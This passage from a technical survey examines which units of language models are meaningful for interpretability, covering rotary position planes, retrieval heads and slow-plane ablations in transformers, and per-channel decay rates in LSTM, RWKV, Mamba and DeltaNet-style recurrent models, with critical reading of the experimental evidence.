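If nothing inside the head depends on position, a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible mixing of the query coordinates. For example, the query (3, 1) and the key (2, 4) have the dot product 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. Adding the second query coordinate to the first gives (4, 1), and subtracting the first key coordinate from the second gives (2, 2), so the dot product is still 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. Building both changes into Q and K applies them to every token, so the model's output stays the same even though query coordinate 1 is now the sum of the original two coordinates.

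O can likewise cancel any mixing of the values. The original transformer's position encoding doesn't restrict any of this, because it adds a vector for each position to the input. Tran and colleagues point out that the head then works as before on a shifted input.

Rotary encoding works inside the head. It groups the query and key coordinates into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns that point around the origin by an angle equal to the token's position times the plane's speed. Since queries and keys turn at the same speed, only the distance between two tokens affects their score:

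plane's contribution = |q| × |k| × cos(α + speed × distance)

Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the query and the key within the plane, and α is the angle between them before rotation. The head sums the contributions of all its planes.

A change of basis now has to cancel out at every distance, so it must give the same result whether it is applied before or after a rotation. This rules out mixing a fast plane with a slow one, because the parts of the mixture turn at different speeds. It also rules out stretching a plane along one axis, because the rotation carries points off that axis. Turning a whole plane by a fixed angle is allowed, and so is scaling it equally in all directions. Tran and colleagues prove that, except for a negligible set of weights, the only freedom left in the queries and keys is one rotation and one scale factor per plane, apart from renumbering the heads. For a head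 of width 128, this cuts the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128.

Rotary encoding therefore identifies planes, but not the individual coordinates within them. Plane 17 turns at its own speed in every equivalent copy of the model, so it can't swap or mix with plane 18. But turning a plane by 45 degrees in both queries and keys gives an equivalent model in which each original coordinate is spread over both axes. Some models rotate only part of the coordinates. The unrotated ones can still mix freely with each other, so the smallest identified unit there is the whole unrotated block.

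The value coordinates can still be rotated freely. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, used this while fine-tuning the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B. They learned rotations that spread out extreme numbers in the values and inside the feed-forward blocks. At full precision, perplexity was 9.56 with or without the rotations. With weights rounded to 4 bits, perplexity was 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 without. So, as in the residual stream, extreme numbers in one coordinate can be specific to one of many equivalent versions of the model.

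### What one can still measure

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which measurements these changes leave unchanged. Even with rotary encoding, the changes can alter the length of a key, the angle between two keys and the main directions of variation among a head's keys. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), in which the first two numbers belong to one plane and the last two to another, have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first plane of every key by 3 and divide the first plane of every query by 3, all scores stay the same, but the keys become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), with a cosine of 0.8. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by dropping tokens based on the cosines between keys within a head. It could therefore drop different tokens in two copies of the same model.

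Any permitted change to the query cancels against the change to the key, so a whole plane's contribution to a score stays the same, although the share from a single coordinate can change.

Training may leave less of this freedom than the mathematics allows. Bento and Seabra note that stretching the weights changes weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, but rotating them does not. For one plane, the penalty is lowest when the query and key weights are equally large, so weight decay pushes the scale factor towards a particular value without affecting the angle. Singh's experiments with rotated queries and keys suggest that Adam might favour some angles, but anyone who relies on this needs to show it in the model they are studying.

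### Why fast planes fail at long range

The rotation speeds of the planes form a geometric sequence. With 128 coordinates and planes numbered from 0 to 63, plane *i* turns by base^(−*i*/64) radians per token, where the base is a constant that the developers choose. Its wavelength, the number of tokens it takes to make a full turn, is 2π × base^(*i*/64).

| Plane | Wavelength with base 10,000 | Wavelength with base 500,000 |
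|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6 tokens | 6 tokens |
| 32 | 628 tokens | 4,400 tokens |
| 63 (slowest) | about 54,000 tokens | about 2.6 million tokens |

Suppose a head has to find a fact that could be anywhere in the last few thousand tokens. Training could set α so that plane 0 makes its largest contribution at a distance of 2,000 tokens. At 2,003 tokens, the plane has turned another 3 radians, and its contribution is almost as large but negative. Over many distances, the contribution averages about zero. Plane 63 with base 10,000 turns only 0.23 radians over 2,000 tokens, so a match that is perfect at distance zero keeps 97% of its strength.

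Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested this argument on a single artificial head. They trained queries, keys and values for 1,000 items and gave the head a random 128 of them at a time, at positions up to 2,048. With rotary encoding, the head learned small weights in the fast-rotating planes. Removing those planes hardly changed the loss, while removing the slow ones raised it a lot. Neither pattern appeared without rotary encoding.

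### Position in the fast planes, content in the slow ones

Fast planes help a head attend to a token at one exact distance. Suppose every token has the same key, and every query is that key rotated back by one position. Query and key then line up exactly for the previous token. One token further back, plane 0 is off by one radian and contributes only 54% of its maximum, while the slowest plane contributes almost the same amount as it did for the previous token.

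In *Round and Round We Go!*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found heads in Gemma 7B that closely follow this construction. Two heads in the first layer used the fast planes much more than the others did. One attended to the current token and the other to the previous one, whatever the words were. Across the model, however, queries and keys were both longest in the slow planes, so the result doesn't depend on how a plane's scale is divided between them. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow planes carry semantic information, because distance affects them least.

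Some heads use both fast and slow planes. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues attribute the apostrophe detection to fast planes and the default to a slow one. They also prove that a single rotating plane can't match content reliably at every distance, because in a long enough text even a slow plane turns far enough to spoil the match. When they trained 2-billion-parameter models without rotation in the slowest quarter of the planes, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 4.463 to 4.441. This is weak support for their account, since removing rotation from the fastest quarter also lowered perplexity slightly, to 4.459.

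That 2024 result came mainly from one model, and later work has extended and complicated it. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues define the two kinds of behaviour exactly in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025). A head acts positionally on a text if swapping the earlier tokens' key vectors leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if each score moves with its key vector. They prove that a head can do both only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score.

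Urrutia and colleagues then swapped blocks of text in a long list of names and favourite colours and measured how attention changed in models from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families. Symbolic heads used slow planes, as expected, but positional heads used moderately fast planes. Heads that relied on the very fastest planes scored high on both measures, meaning they spread their attention almost evenly. In small one-head transformers, they could control performance by changing which planes were available to the head. It failed at a purely positional task when it had only slow planes, and did worse at a purely symbolic one when it had only fast planes.

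A different question is whether a head shifts from one plane to another as distance grows. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, measured each plane's contribution to the scores in Llama-2-7B and in versions of it that developers had extended to longer texts. In some heads, slower planes dominated as the distance increased, but other heads showed no such relationship. Silencing the 5% or 10% of heads with the strongest relationship clearly reduced accuracy on questions about long texts, while silencing random heads had no significant effect. This shows that those heads matter but not that their slow planes do, because the intervention removed whole heads. (Confusingly, Hong and colleagues call them "positional heads", although Barbero and colleagues use that term for heads that attend to a fixed distance.)

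### Retrieval heads and streaming heads

To test whether slow planes matter for distant text, researchers first have to find the heads that read it. The usual candidates are retrieval heads, which Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a short statement (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and ask the model to repeat it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) explains how each head is scored. A head retrieves a needle token if, at a given step, it attends to that token more than any other and the model generates that token. The head's score measures how much of the needle it retrieves in this way.

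Wu and colleagues found that models use the same retrieval heads as their base model after chat training or further training on longer texts. This shows that the heads survive further training, but, as with shared residual axes, it isn't independent replication because the models come from the same base.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues define retrieval heads differently in *DuoAttention* (2024). They give every head a gate that blends its normal attention with a version restricted to recent tokens and attention sinks. After training the gates on artificial data, they classify heads that need their normal attention as retrieval heads and the rest as streaming heads. The classification depends on what the model loses when a head can't attend to distant context, not on whether the head copies anything.

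Engineers can make practical use of this division. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) let 15% of heads read the whole text and kept nearly all of the original accuracy after a few hundred steps of training. But the other heads could still see the last 8,192 tokens, so the result doesn't show that 85% of heads use only nearby text in any ordinary sense. An older method, RazorAttention, needs no training. Also with 15% of heads reading the whole text, it lowered the average score on the long-text benchmark LongBench only from 53.80 to 52.98, but the score on Musique, whose questions require several linked facts, fell from 38.30 to 29.15.

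In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) tested whether models depend on retrieval heads to recall a passphrase of five random characters placed in the text of a book. A head counted as a retrieval head if its most attended token was in the passphrase on more than 10% of trials, measured as the model began its answer. In OLMo-2-7B, 87 of 1,024 heads qualified. Silencing all 87 cut recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while silencing 87 random other heads left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5-7B, silencing 58 retrieval heads cut recall only to 0.58, so the remaining heads could still support much of the recall.

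The evidence for the group is much stronger than the evidence for any individual head. Bayram also identified retrieval heads with a stricter detector, which measures attention back to the needle from each token of the answer. Of all the heads that either detector selected, both selected only 47% in OLMo-2 and 22% in Qwen. The number of retrieval heads is also unstable. Late OLMo-2 checkpoints had between 300 and 449, compared with 87 in the finished model. A statement such as "this head is a retrieval head" therefore needs to specify the detector, the threshold and the texts.

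### Removing planes from retrieval heads

Chiang and Yogatama removed parts of the queries in three language models while the models answered questions from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They did this in every head that directed more than half of its attention from the question and answer to the documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over trials with the answer in the first, tenth or last document. The final column covers only trials with the answer in the last document, the one closest to the question.

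| Model | Nothing removed | Fastest 32 of 128 coordinates removed | Slowest 32 removed | Slowest 32 removed, answer nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.09 | 53.39 | 15.18 | 36.20 (from 48.59) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.66 | 56.90 | 36.57 | 46.48 (from 57.21) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.72 | 56.53 | 0.58 | 0.98 (from 58.61) |

Llama shows the clearest effect of distance. Removing the slowest 32 coordinates cut its accuracy from 60.49 to 4.07 when the answer was in the first document, but only from 48.59 to 36.20 when it was in the last. With just 16 removed, accuracy on the last document didn't fall. Qwen failed at every distance, so its slow coordinates can't matter only for distant text. Removing them may have damaged something the model needs for any answer.

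The order in which software stores the coordinates complicates these results. In the models that Bayram studied, coordinate *j* forms a plane with coordinate *j* + 64 rather than with its neighbour. The last 32 stored coordinates are therefore one half of each of the 32 slower planes, not the 16 slowest planes. Chiang and Yogatama mention the reordering in a footnote and assume an order by speed, but Bayram implies that they masked by stored position. If so, the contrast between fast and slow still holds, but they removed half of each of 32 planes instead of 16 whole planes, and half a plane is not a unit of the architecture.

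Bayram sorted the coordinates by their actual rotation speed and added controls. Removing 16 coordinates from one head of OLMo-2 never changed recall, so Bayram did the same to the 30 strongest retrieval heads at once, using texts of 4,096 tokens with the needle in the middle.

| Coordinates removed per head | Recall without the slowest | Recall without random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
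| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Removing the 16 fastest coordinates had no effect, and neither did removing the 16 slowest from other heads in the same layers. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.9% when the retrieval heads lost their 16 slowest coordinates. These checks suggest that the slow coordinates of retrieval heads matter mainly for retrieval. But Bayram ran them with 16 coordinates removed, which had lowered recall only to 0.885, so they don't show that the collapse at 32 is equally specific. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 16 slow coordinates cut recall to 0.31 and raised perplexity by about 10%, which again suggests a more general role.

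The random control could also be stronger. Removing 32 random coordinates typically takes one coordinate from each of about 24 planes and both from only about four. Removing 16 random planes would be a cleaner comparison. But slow planes tend to contribute more to the scores than fast ones do, so the best control would remove other planes that contribute as much as the slow ones.

The effect also depends on the number of heads. In Mistral-7B, removing slow coordinates from 30 of 97 retrieval heads lowered recall by 0.005, and removing them from all 97 lowered it by 0.69. Testing only 30 heads would have suggested that Mistral doesn't depend on slow coordinates. When Bayram removed them from half of the retrieval heads in each of five models, recall fell in all five. In Mistral, however, the same removal in heads thought to be unrelated to retrieval also destroyed recall. With the stricter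 detector, removal in the unrelated heads had no effect, so the first detector had probably missed many of the relevant heads. Most of these runs used a single random seed.

Bayram interprets the slow planes as encoding long-range position, but they more likely let a head recognise the right content wherever it is. OLMo-2 has a base of 500,000, so the fastest of its 16 slowest planes has a wavelength of about 118,000 tokens. Over the roughly 2,000 tokens between the needle and the question in the experiment, that plane turns by about 6 degrees, which reduces the score of a perfect match by less than 1%. The slow planes therefore carry almost no information about position at this range.

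A result from Zhou and colleagues separately supports this reading. For each retrieval head, they trained a small projection that reduced its queries and keys, before rotary encoding, to 16 numbers. Without rotary position information, these were enough to find over 90% of what the head needed. The 16 numbers are learned combinations of coordinates, so they define a subspace rather than a set of channels.

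The slow planes are the ones that still work at long range, but they also work at short range, and Qwen seems to need them there. Saying that they "specialise in distant text" is therefore too strong. The fast planes are more restricted, since they can help only when the distance is short or fixed.

### Weight norms and a measure that ignores the basis

Chiang and Yogatama used the row norms of Q as a quick guide to which coordinates are important, since these norms can be computed from the weights alone. Each norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that produce one query coordinate. The norms increased towards the slow coordinates in all three of their models.

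Bayram found that the norms were a poor guide to what retrieval depends on. Removing the 16 coordinates with the largest norms from OLMo-2's strongest retrieval heads left recall at 1.00. Retrieval heads had larger average norms than other heads in OLMo-2 but smaller ones in Qwen, and there was no significant difference in two Llama models. The norms can mislead because they depend on each plane's scale and angle, which can change without affecting the attention scores.

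Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a measure that avoids this problem. Let R(Δ) be the rotation for two tokens Δ positions apart. The score of a pair of tokens then depends on the matrix QᵀR(Δ)K, which would be QᵀK without rotary encoding. Bento's measure is

ρ = average over Δ of ‖QᵀR(Δ)K − QᵀK‖² / ‖QᵀK‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the model's context length. No permitted change of basis affects either matrix, so ρ is a property of the head and not of the stored coordinates. If a head used a single plane, the ratio would be 4 at distances where the plane had turned half a circle and close to 0 where it had barely moved. A low ρ therefore indicates a head that relies mostly on slow planes.

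In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a lower ρ behaved more like induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. This makes sense because an induction head has to recognise a repeated token at any distance. The ten strongest induction heads were in the lowest 7% of heads by ρ in TinyLlama-1.1B, but only in the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B, so a low ρ narrows the search for induction heads but isn't enough to identify them.

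Bento also applied YaRN, a method that changes the rotary speeds to handle longer texts, to only the half of Mistral's heads with the highest ρ. Perplexity on short texts rose from 7.63 to 12.92, compared with 19.37 when YaRN changed all heads. Changing half as many heads should raise perplexity less whichever heads are chosen, so without a random half for comparison, the result is weak evidence about ρ.

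Bento states that ρ measures capacity, not use, so a head with a high ρ can respond to position but may not do so on a given text. If ρ is zero, the rotary encoding has no effect on the head's scores at the distances in the average, so a matching token gets the same score whether it is 4 tokens back or 4,096. Such a head can read distant text, but its scores do not favour distant text over recent text.

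## Channels with their own decay rate in recurrent models

The architectural case for treating a single channel as a unit is strongest in recurrent models, because in many of them, though not all, each channel's memory decays at its own rate. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect these channels. But slow decay alone doesn't make a channel a specialist in distant text.

### When decay identifies the channels

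Suppose two channels hold the values a and b and have decay factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Before the next input arrives, the values become 0.9a and 0.5b. A rewritten model could instead store the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b. The sum would then become 0.9a + 0.5b, which equals 0.7s + 0.2d. Updating the sum requires the difference too, so the rewritten memory no longer has one decay factor per coordinate. If both factors were 0.9, the sum would become 0.9s and the difference 0.9d, and the rewritten model would have the same form as the original.

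A change of basis P turns the diagonal matrix of decay factors D into PDP⁻¹. To keep the matrix diagonal, P can combine only channels with equal decay factors. If all the factors differ, P can only reorder the channels, rescale them and flip their signs. In models whose decay factors depend on the token, two channels can mix only if their factors agree at every token.

The weights that read from a channel can undo a rescaling of its values, as with the planes of rotary encoding. The size of the values in a channel's memory is therefore a poor guide to how much the channel matters.

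A linear recurrence multiplies its memory by a matrix at each token, and its channels become special when that matrix is restricted to one decay factor per channel. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) notes that with a full matrix, one can choose the basis of the memory freely without affecting how outputs depend on inputs. Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, gives the exact condition under which a recurrence has separate channels in some fixed basis. Each update matrix must be diagonalisable, and all of them must commute, meaning that applying any two in either order gives the same result.

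The basis has to be fixed, because a basis that changes from token to token can remove the decay. If a channel has a decay factor of 0.5, the model could store the channel's memory at token *t* multiplied by 2ᵗ, and divide by 2ᵗ when reading it. The outputs would be the same, but nothing in the stored memory would decay. If the decay factors depend on the text, the multiplier depends on every token so far. Rochau points out that the rewritten model may then need the whole preceding text to compute its weights, whereas the original needs only a short window. A decay factor is therefore meaningful for a model that computes its weights locally, but the model's outputs alone don't determine the decay factor.

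### Which designs have separate channels

The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which dominated language modelling before transformers, updates the memory of each unit by the rule

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate value

Each LSTM unit has a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the text and acts as a decay factor for the unit's memory. The LSTM applies a nonlinear function to each unit's memory separately, which rules out mixing units even if their forget gates are equal. But each unit's output affects the gates and candidate values of every unit at the next token, so information can leave one unit's memory and remain in another's.

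In the first version of RWKV, a recurrent language model that Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023) scaled to 14 billion parameters in *RWKV*, each channel learns one decay factor, which is the same for every token. In Mamba, the cells within a channel decay at different rates, so the cell is the smallest unit that the recurrence treats separately. Mamba's channels also have a special status, because an activation function and a gate act on each channel separately.

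Many later designs store a table for each head, with one row per key channel and one column per value channel. At each token, the model adds the product of key entry *i* and value entry *j* to the cell in row *i* and column *j*. It reads the table by multiplying it by a query. Mamba-2 gives the whole table a single decay factor, so the key channels can mix freely, as in an attention head without rotary encoding. A Mamba-2 head can therefore decay slowly, but no channel within it can decay more slowly than the others. Other parts of the layer may still favour particular channels. Mamba-3 adds rotations that act on pairs of coordinates, so the plane each pair spans matters more than either coordinate alone, as in rotary encoding.

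DeltaNet adds a step that mixes channels. Before it writes a new value, it subtracts what the memory already returns for the current key. This multiplies the old memory by I − βkkᵀ, where k is the key and β is a token-dependent strength. When β = 1 and k has length 1, the step erases everything stored along k. Two such erasures usually don't commute, because their keys point in different directions. Rochau therefore concludes that, outside degenerate cases, no fixed basis separates the channels of DeltaNet, its extension DeltaProduct, or the later RWKV-7.

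Gated DeltaNet adds one decay factor per head to this scheme. Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer of the model Kimi Linear, has one per key channel instead. *FG²-GDN* (2026) writes its update as

new memory = (I − βkkᵀ) × D × old memory + βkvᵀ

where v is the value and D is a diagonal matrix with a decay factor for each key channel. If these factors differ, rotating the key channels would make D non-diagonal, and stretching one of them would spoil the symmetry of kkᵀ. Only renumbering and sign flips remain, so the key channels have a stronger architectural status here than in a purely diagonal recurrence. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), the separate factors let the model keep some feature dimensions while it clears others more aggressively.

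But erasure can move content between these key channels. Suppose channel 1 holds 1 and channel 2 holds 0, and the next token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1. If we ignore decay and the new value, erasure leaves 0.64 in channel 1 and −0.48 in channel 2. Part of the old content is now in channel 2, where it will decay at a different rate. A channel's decay factor therefore doesn't determine how long information that started there will last.

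*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) extends the idea by giving each key channel its own erasing strength and each value channel its own writing strength. This gives the value channels a special status too, although they have no decay factors of their own.

| Design | What has its own decay factor | Does the memory update mix channels? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | each unit | only through the gates and candidate values |
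| RWKV (2023) | each channel | no |
| Mamba | each cell within a channel | no |
| Mamba-2 | each head | no |
| Gated DeltaNet | each head | yes |
| Kimi Delta Attention | each key channel | yes |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | each key channel | yes |

Recent models use both per-head and per-channel decay. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (Park, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2, that Qwen3-Next and the Qwen3.8 family use Gated DeltaNet, and that Kimi Linear and Kimi K3 use Kimi Delta Attention. A claim about a slowly decaying channel makes sense for the Kimi models, but for Nemotron 3 and Qwen3.8 it has to be about a head.

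### Slow decay and distant text

A channel's half-life is the number of tokens after which half of a token's contribution remains. For a constant decay factor,

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(decay factor)

A decay factor of 0.9 gives a half-life of 6.6 tokens, 0.99 gives 69, and 0.999 gives 693. Some researchers instead report the time after which 1/*e*, or 37%, remains. This is −1/ln(decay factor), or 1.44 times the half-life.

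A long half-life means that a channel can retain distant text, but not that it favours distant text, because it retains at least as much from nearby text. The table compares a slow channel and a fast one that receive the same input. The final column shows the result when a later neuron subtracts the fast channel from the slow one.

| Tokens back | Slow channel (0.999) | Fast channel (0.9) | Slow minus fast |
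|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The slow channel gives a token 50 positions back almost the same weight as the current token. The difference between the two channels gives no weight to the current token and the most weight to text about 45 tokens back. So the specialist in distant text is a direction that combines both channels. Storing this direction as a coordinate would break the rule of one decay factor per channel, as in the example with sums and differences. The architecture therefore identifies the channels as units of storage, even though the distant-text feature combines them.

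In one sense, the slow channel contains mostly distant text. In a long text, the most recent 50 tokens account for only 5% of its total weight, compared with 99.5% in the fast channel. A researcher who measures how much of each channel's activity comes from text more than 50 tokens back will therefore find a large difference. But distant text makes up most of the slow channel's weight because there are many more distant tokens than recent ones, not because the channel weights any distant token more heavily than a recent one.

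Ablation can mislead here too. If a researcher silences the fast channel, the neuron that computed the difference between the two channels receives only the slow one, so it starts to respond to recent text. The model may then fail at a task that depends on distant text, and the researcher could conclude that the fast channel carries distant information, although it holds almost nothing from 50 tokens back.

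A single Mamba channel can perform this subtraction internally. Its cells receive the same input but decay at different rates, and its output is a weighted sum of the cells in which some weights can be negative. A channel can also specialise by storing only some of its input. For example, a channel with a decay factor of 0.999 that writes only when a document's title appears will hold only distant text later in the document. Either mechanism would justify calling the channel a distant-text specialist, but neither can be identified from the channel's decay factors alone.

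In *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, You, Tang and colleagues (2024) show that the information a model retains can differ from the information it uses. They trained 130-million-parameter Mamba models to return the value paired with a given key. In one test, the same key appeared many times with different values. Models trained on texts with the pairs at the beginning mostly returned values from the first quarter of the sequence, while models trained with the pairs at the end mostly returned values from the last quarter. If a model wrote all the values equally strongly and let them decay, the latest one would have the most weight, so the models that preferred early values must have treated the values unequally when writing or reading them. Training on different layouts may also have changed the decay factors, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

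### Timescales in LSTMs

Claims that single recurrent units specialise in short or long contexts predate Mamba. In *Multi-Timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) defined a unit's timescale as −1/ln(average forget gate), the time after which 37% of its memory remains. In an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, more than 90% of the units had timescales under 10 words.

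The timescales depended on the training text. Mahto and colleagues also generated an artificial corpus in which each word depended only on the word before it. An LSTM trained on this corpus had timescales concentrated around half a word, while the LSTM trained on real text had a wide range of timescales. They attribute the wide range to the statistics of language, in which the dependence between two words declines roughly as a power of the distance between them. A single exponential decay eventually falls faster than any power law, but a suitable mixture of many exponentials can follow one. If this explanation is right, the model's sensitivity to distant text is a property of the whole population of units, even though each unit has its own timescale.

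An average forget gate can misrepresent what a unit does. Suppose a unit's gate is 0.99 for nine words and 0.01 at the full stop after them. The arithmetic mean is 0.892, which gives a timescale of 8.7 words. The geometric mean, which reflects how successive gates multiply the memory, gives a timescale of 2.1 words. Neither timescale shows that the unit keeps almost all of its memory until the full stop and then erases nearly all of it.

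Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, avoided this problem by measuring activity instead of gates. They studied the second layer of an LSTM with 650 units per layer:

1. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and split each one at ", and".
2. They ran the model on each second half twice, once after its real first half and once after other passages from the novel.
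3. For each unit, they measured how many words it took for the difference in activity between the two runs to fall by half.

Because the input was the same from the split onwards, any remaining difference had to come from the earlier text. This comparison also captures information that moves between units, which can't be read from a forget gate. Of the 635 units whose timescales could be measured, about 70% had timescales under 3 words and about 13% had timescales over 7 words. One of the slower units, at about 7 words, had been linked in earlier research to the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure. The timescales were similar on Wikipedia text, with a correlation of 0.82.

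However, when they replaced the ", and" with a full stop, most units showed almost no dependence on the earlier text. A unit's timescale therefore depends partly on the text, so anyone claiming that a unit "remembers seven words" needs to specify where in the text those words are.

Both groups of researchers then removed units. Mahto and colleagues built a second LSTM with timescales that they chose before training and kept fixed. They divided its middle layer into 23 groups of 50 units, sorted by timescale, and silenced one group at a time. Silencing units with timescales of 20 to 300 words did the most harm to predictions of rare words, and silencing the units with the shortest timescales did the most harm to predictions of the most common words. Because the groups were the same size, this is reasonable evidence that units with different timescales serve different functions in that model.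 But the researchers did not compare the groups with random sets of units, and they used word frequency as an indirect measure of how far back the relevant context lies, relying on earlier findings that rare words depend more on distant context.

Chien and colleagues removed two groups of slow units separately and compared each removal with removing random units. The first group was ten "integrator" units, which had some of the longest timescales. The second was nine "controller" units, which had medium to long timescales and strong connections to other units. Removing the integrators reduced the probability of the correct word less than removing random units did overall, but slightly more on the last word of each sentence, where the most context is available. Removing the controllers did much more harm than removing random units overall, but less on final words. The two groups thus had opposite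 effects, so a long timescale doesn't predict what a unit contributes. The selection also depended on connections, not only timescales, and no similar integrator group appeared in a character-level LSTM or in a GRU, a related type of recurrent network.

### Decay rates in RWKV and in a one-layer model

RWKV's decay factors are easy to inspect because they don't depend on the text. Peng and colleagues plotted them for every layer of a model with 169 million parameters. Many factors in the first layer were close to 0, and several in the last layers were close to or equal to 1. The researchers associate the first layer with local operations such as parsing text, and the last layers with information that persists throughout the context.

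They also mention that part of this pattern comes from the initial values of the parameters, which they chose to speed up training. Their formula for channel *i* of *d* channels, in layer *l* of *L* layers, is

starting value = −5 + 8 × (*i*/(*d* − 1))^(0.7 + 1.3*l*/(*L* − 1))

Channel and layer numbers start at 0. The decay rate can't be negative, so the starting value is presumably its logarithm, and the decay factor is *e* to the power of minus the rate. If so, the plotted pattern exists before training begins. In the first layer, 14% of channels start with decay factors above 0.95, compared with 50% in the last layer. The share starting below 0.05 is 32% in the first layer and 13% in the last.

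Training probably lengthened some channels' memory, because the slowest channels start with a decay factor of 0.993, a half-life of about 103 tokens, and some trained factors reached 1. Measuring how much of the pattern the model learned would require comparing each channel's final factor with its starting value. The initialisation formula also assigns slow decay to low-numbered channels in every layer, so if several RWKV models had slow channels in the same positions, their shared initialisation could be the reason.

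Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, reports that some heads are fast and others slow. The model has 130 million parameters and a single recurrent layer, which it applies once per token. Its memory consists of 15 heads of identical design, each with one decay factor that depends on the text. After training, the memory in six heads decayed to 37% in 1 to 3 tokens, and in the other nine it took 5 to 322 tokens. Wang calls these times half-lives, but the slowest head's true half-life is about 223 tokens.

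Heads are the right unit for a claim about decay in this model, because each has a single decay factor. They may lie on a continuum rather than form two distinct groups, since the gap between the groups runs only from 3 to 5 tokens, while the slow group alone covers a 60-fold range. The heads also use DeltaNet's rule for replacing old values, so later tokens can erase information that decay alone would have preserved. The measured times therefore describe how long content would last if nothing overwrote it.

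Wang wrote that only an ablation could show whether the model uses the slow heads for long-range prediction, but had not run one. The results also come from a single training run. The evidence supports the claim that the heads differ in how long they can retain information, but not yet that they specialise in recent or distant text.

### LongMamba's local and global channels

LongMamba goes further by intervening on slow channels as well as measuring them. Ye and colleagues first plotted how strongly each channel of a small Mamba model weighted earlier tokens. In one group of channels, only nearby tokens had weights above 0.001, while in a second group, tokens from anywhere in the 2,000-token training length did. When they gave the model 16,000 tokens, the second group couldn't reach back to the beginning because the decay had accumulated over too many tokens.

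In Mamba, one number per token and channel controls both how much old memory decays and how strongly the new token is written. A token with a small value writes little and causes little decay, but the decay compounds over many such tokens. If each one preserves 99% of the memory, only 0.004% remains after 1,000 of them. In the global channels, LongMamba therefore skips tokens whose value falls below a threshold, so they neither write to the memory nor weaken it. It sets the threshold so that the total decay over a long text is about the same as over the training length.

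The gains were large on LongBench-E, a set of 13 long-text tasks. The table also shows the cut-off, which is the fraction of a channel's memory that must survive the training length for the channel to be called global. The half-lives are for a channel exactly at the cut-off with a constant decay factor.

| Model | Cut-off | Half-life at the cut-off | Average score without LongMamba | Average score with LongMamba |
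|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 10⁻³⁰ | 20 tokens | 8.37 | 17.33 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 0.05 | about 460 tokens | 8.21 | 17.34 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 10⁻⁵ | about 240 tokens | 11.43 | 17.82 |

The cut-off for Mamba-1.4B is so low that a channel with a half-life of 20 tokens would count as global, a label that was supposed to mean a reach comparable to the whole training length. Such a channel keeps a thousandth of a token's contribution after 200 tokens and practically nothing after 2,000. Real decay factors vary from token to token, so a channel near the cut-off might retain information for long stretches and lose it at a few points, but the rule gives it the same label as a channel that decays steadily.

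Ye and colleagues also calculate the fraction of its memory that each cell in a channel would retain over the training length, then apply the cut-off to the average of these fractions. The cell that decays most slowly dominates this average. If one cell in a channel of 16 retains half of its memory and the other 15 retain nothing, the average is still 0.03. With a cut-off of 10⁻³⁰, this channel would count as global, although nearly all of its cells are local. In Mamba-2, all channels in a head share one decay factor, so the rule effectively classifies whole heads rather than single channels.

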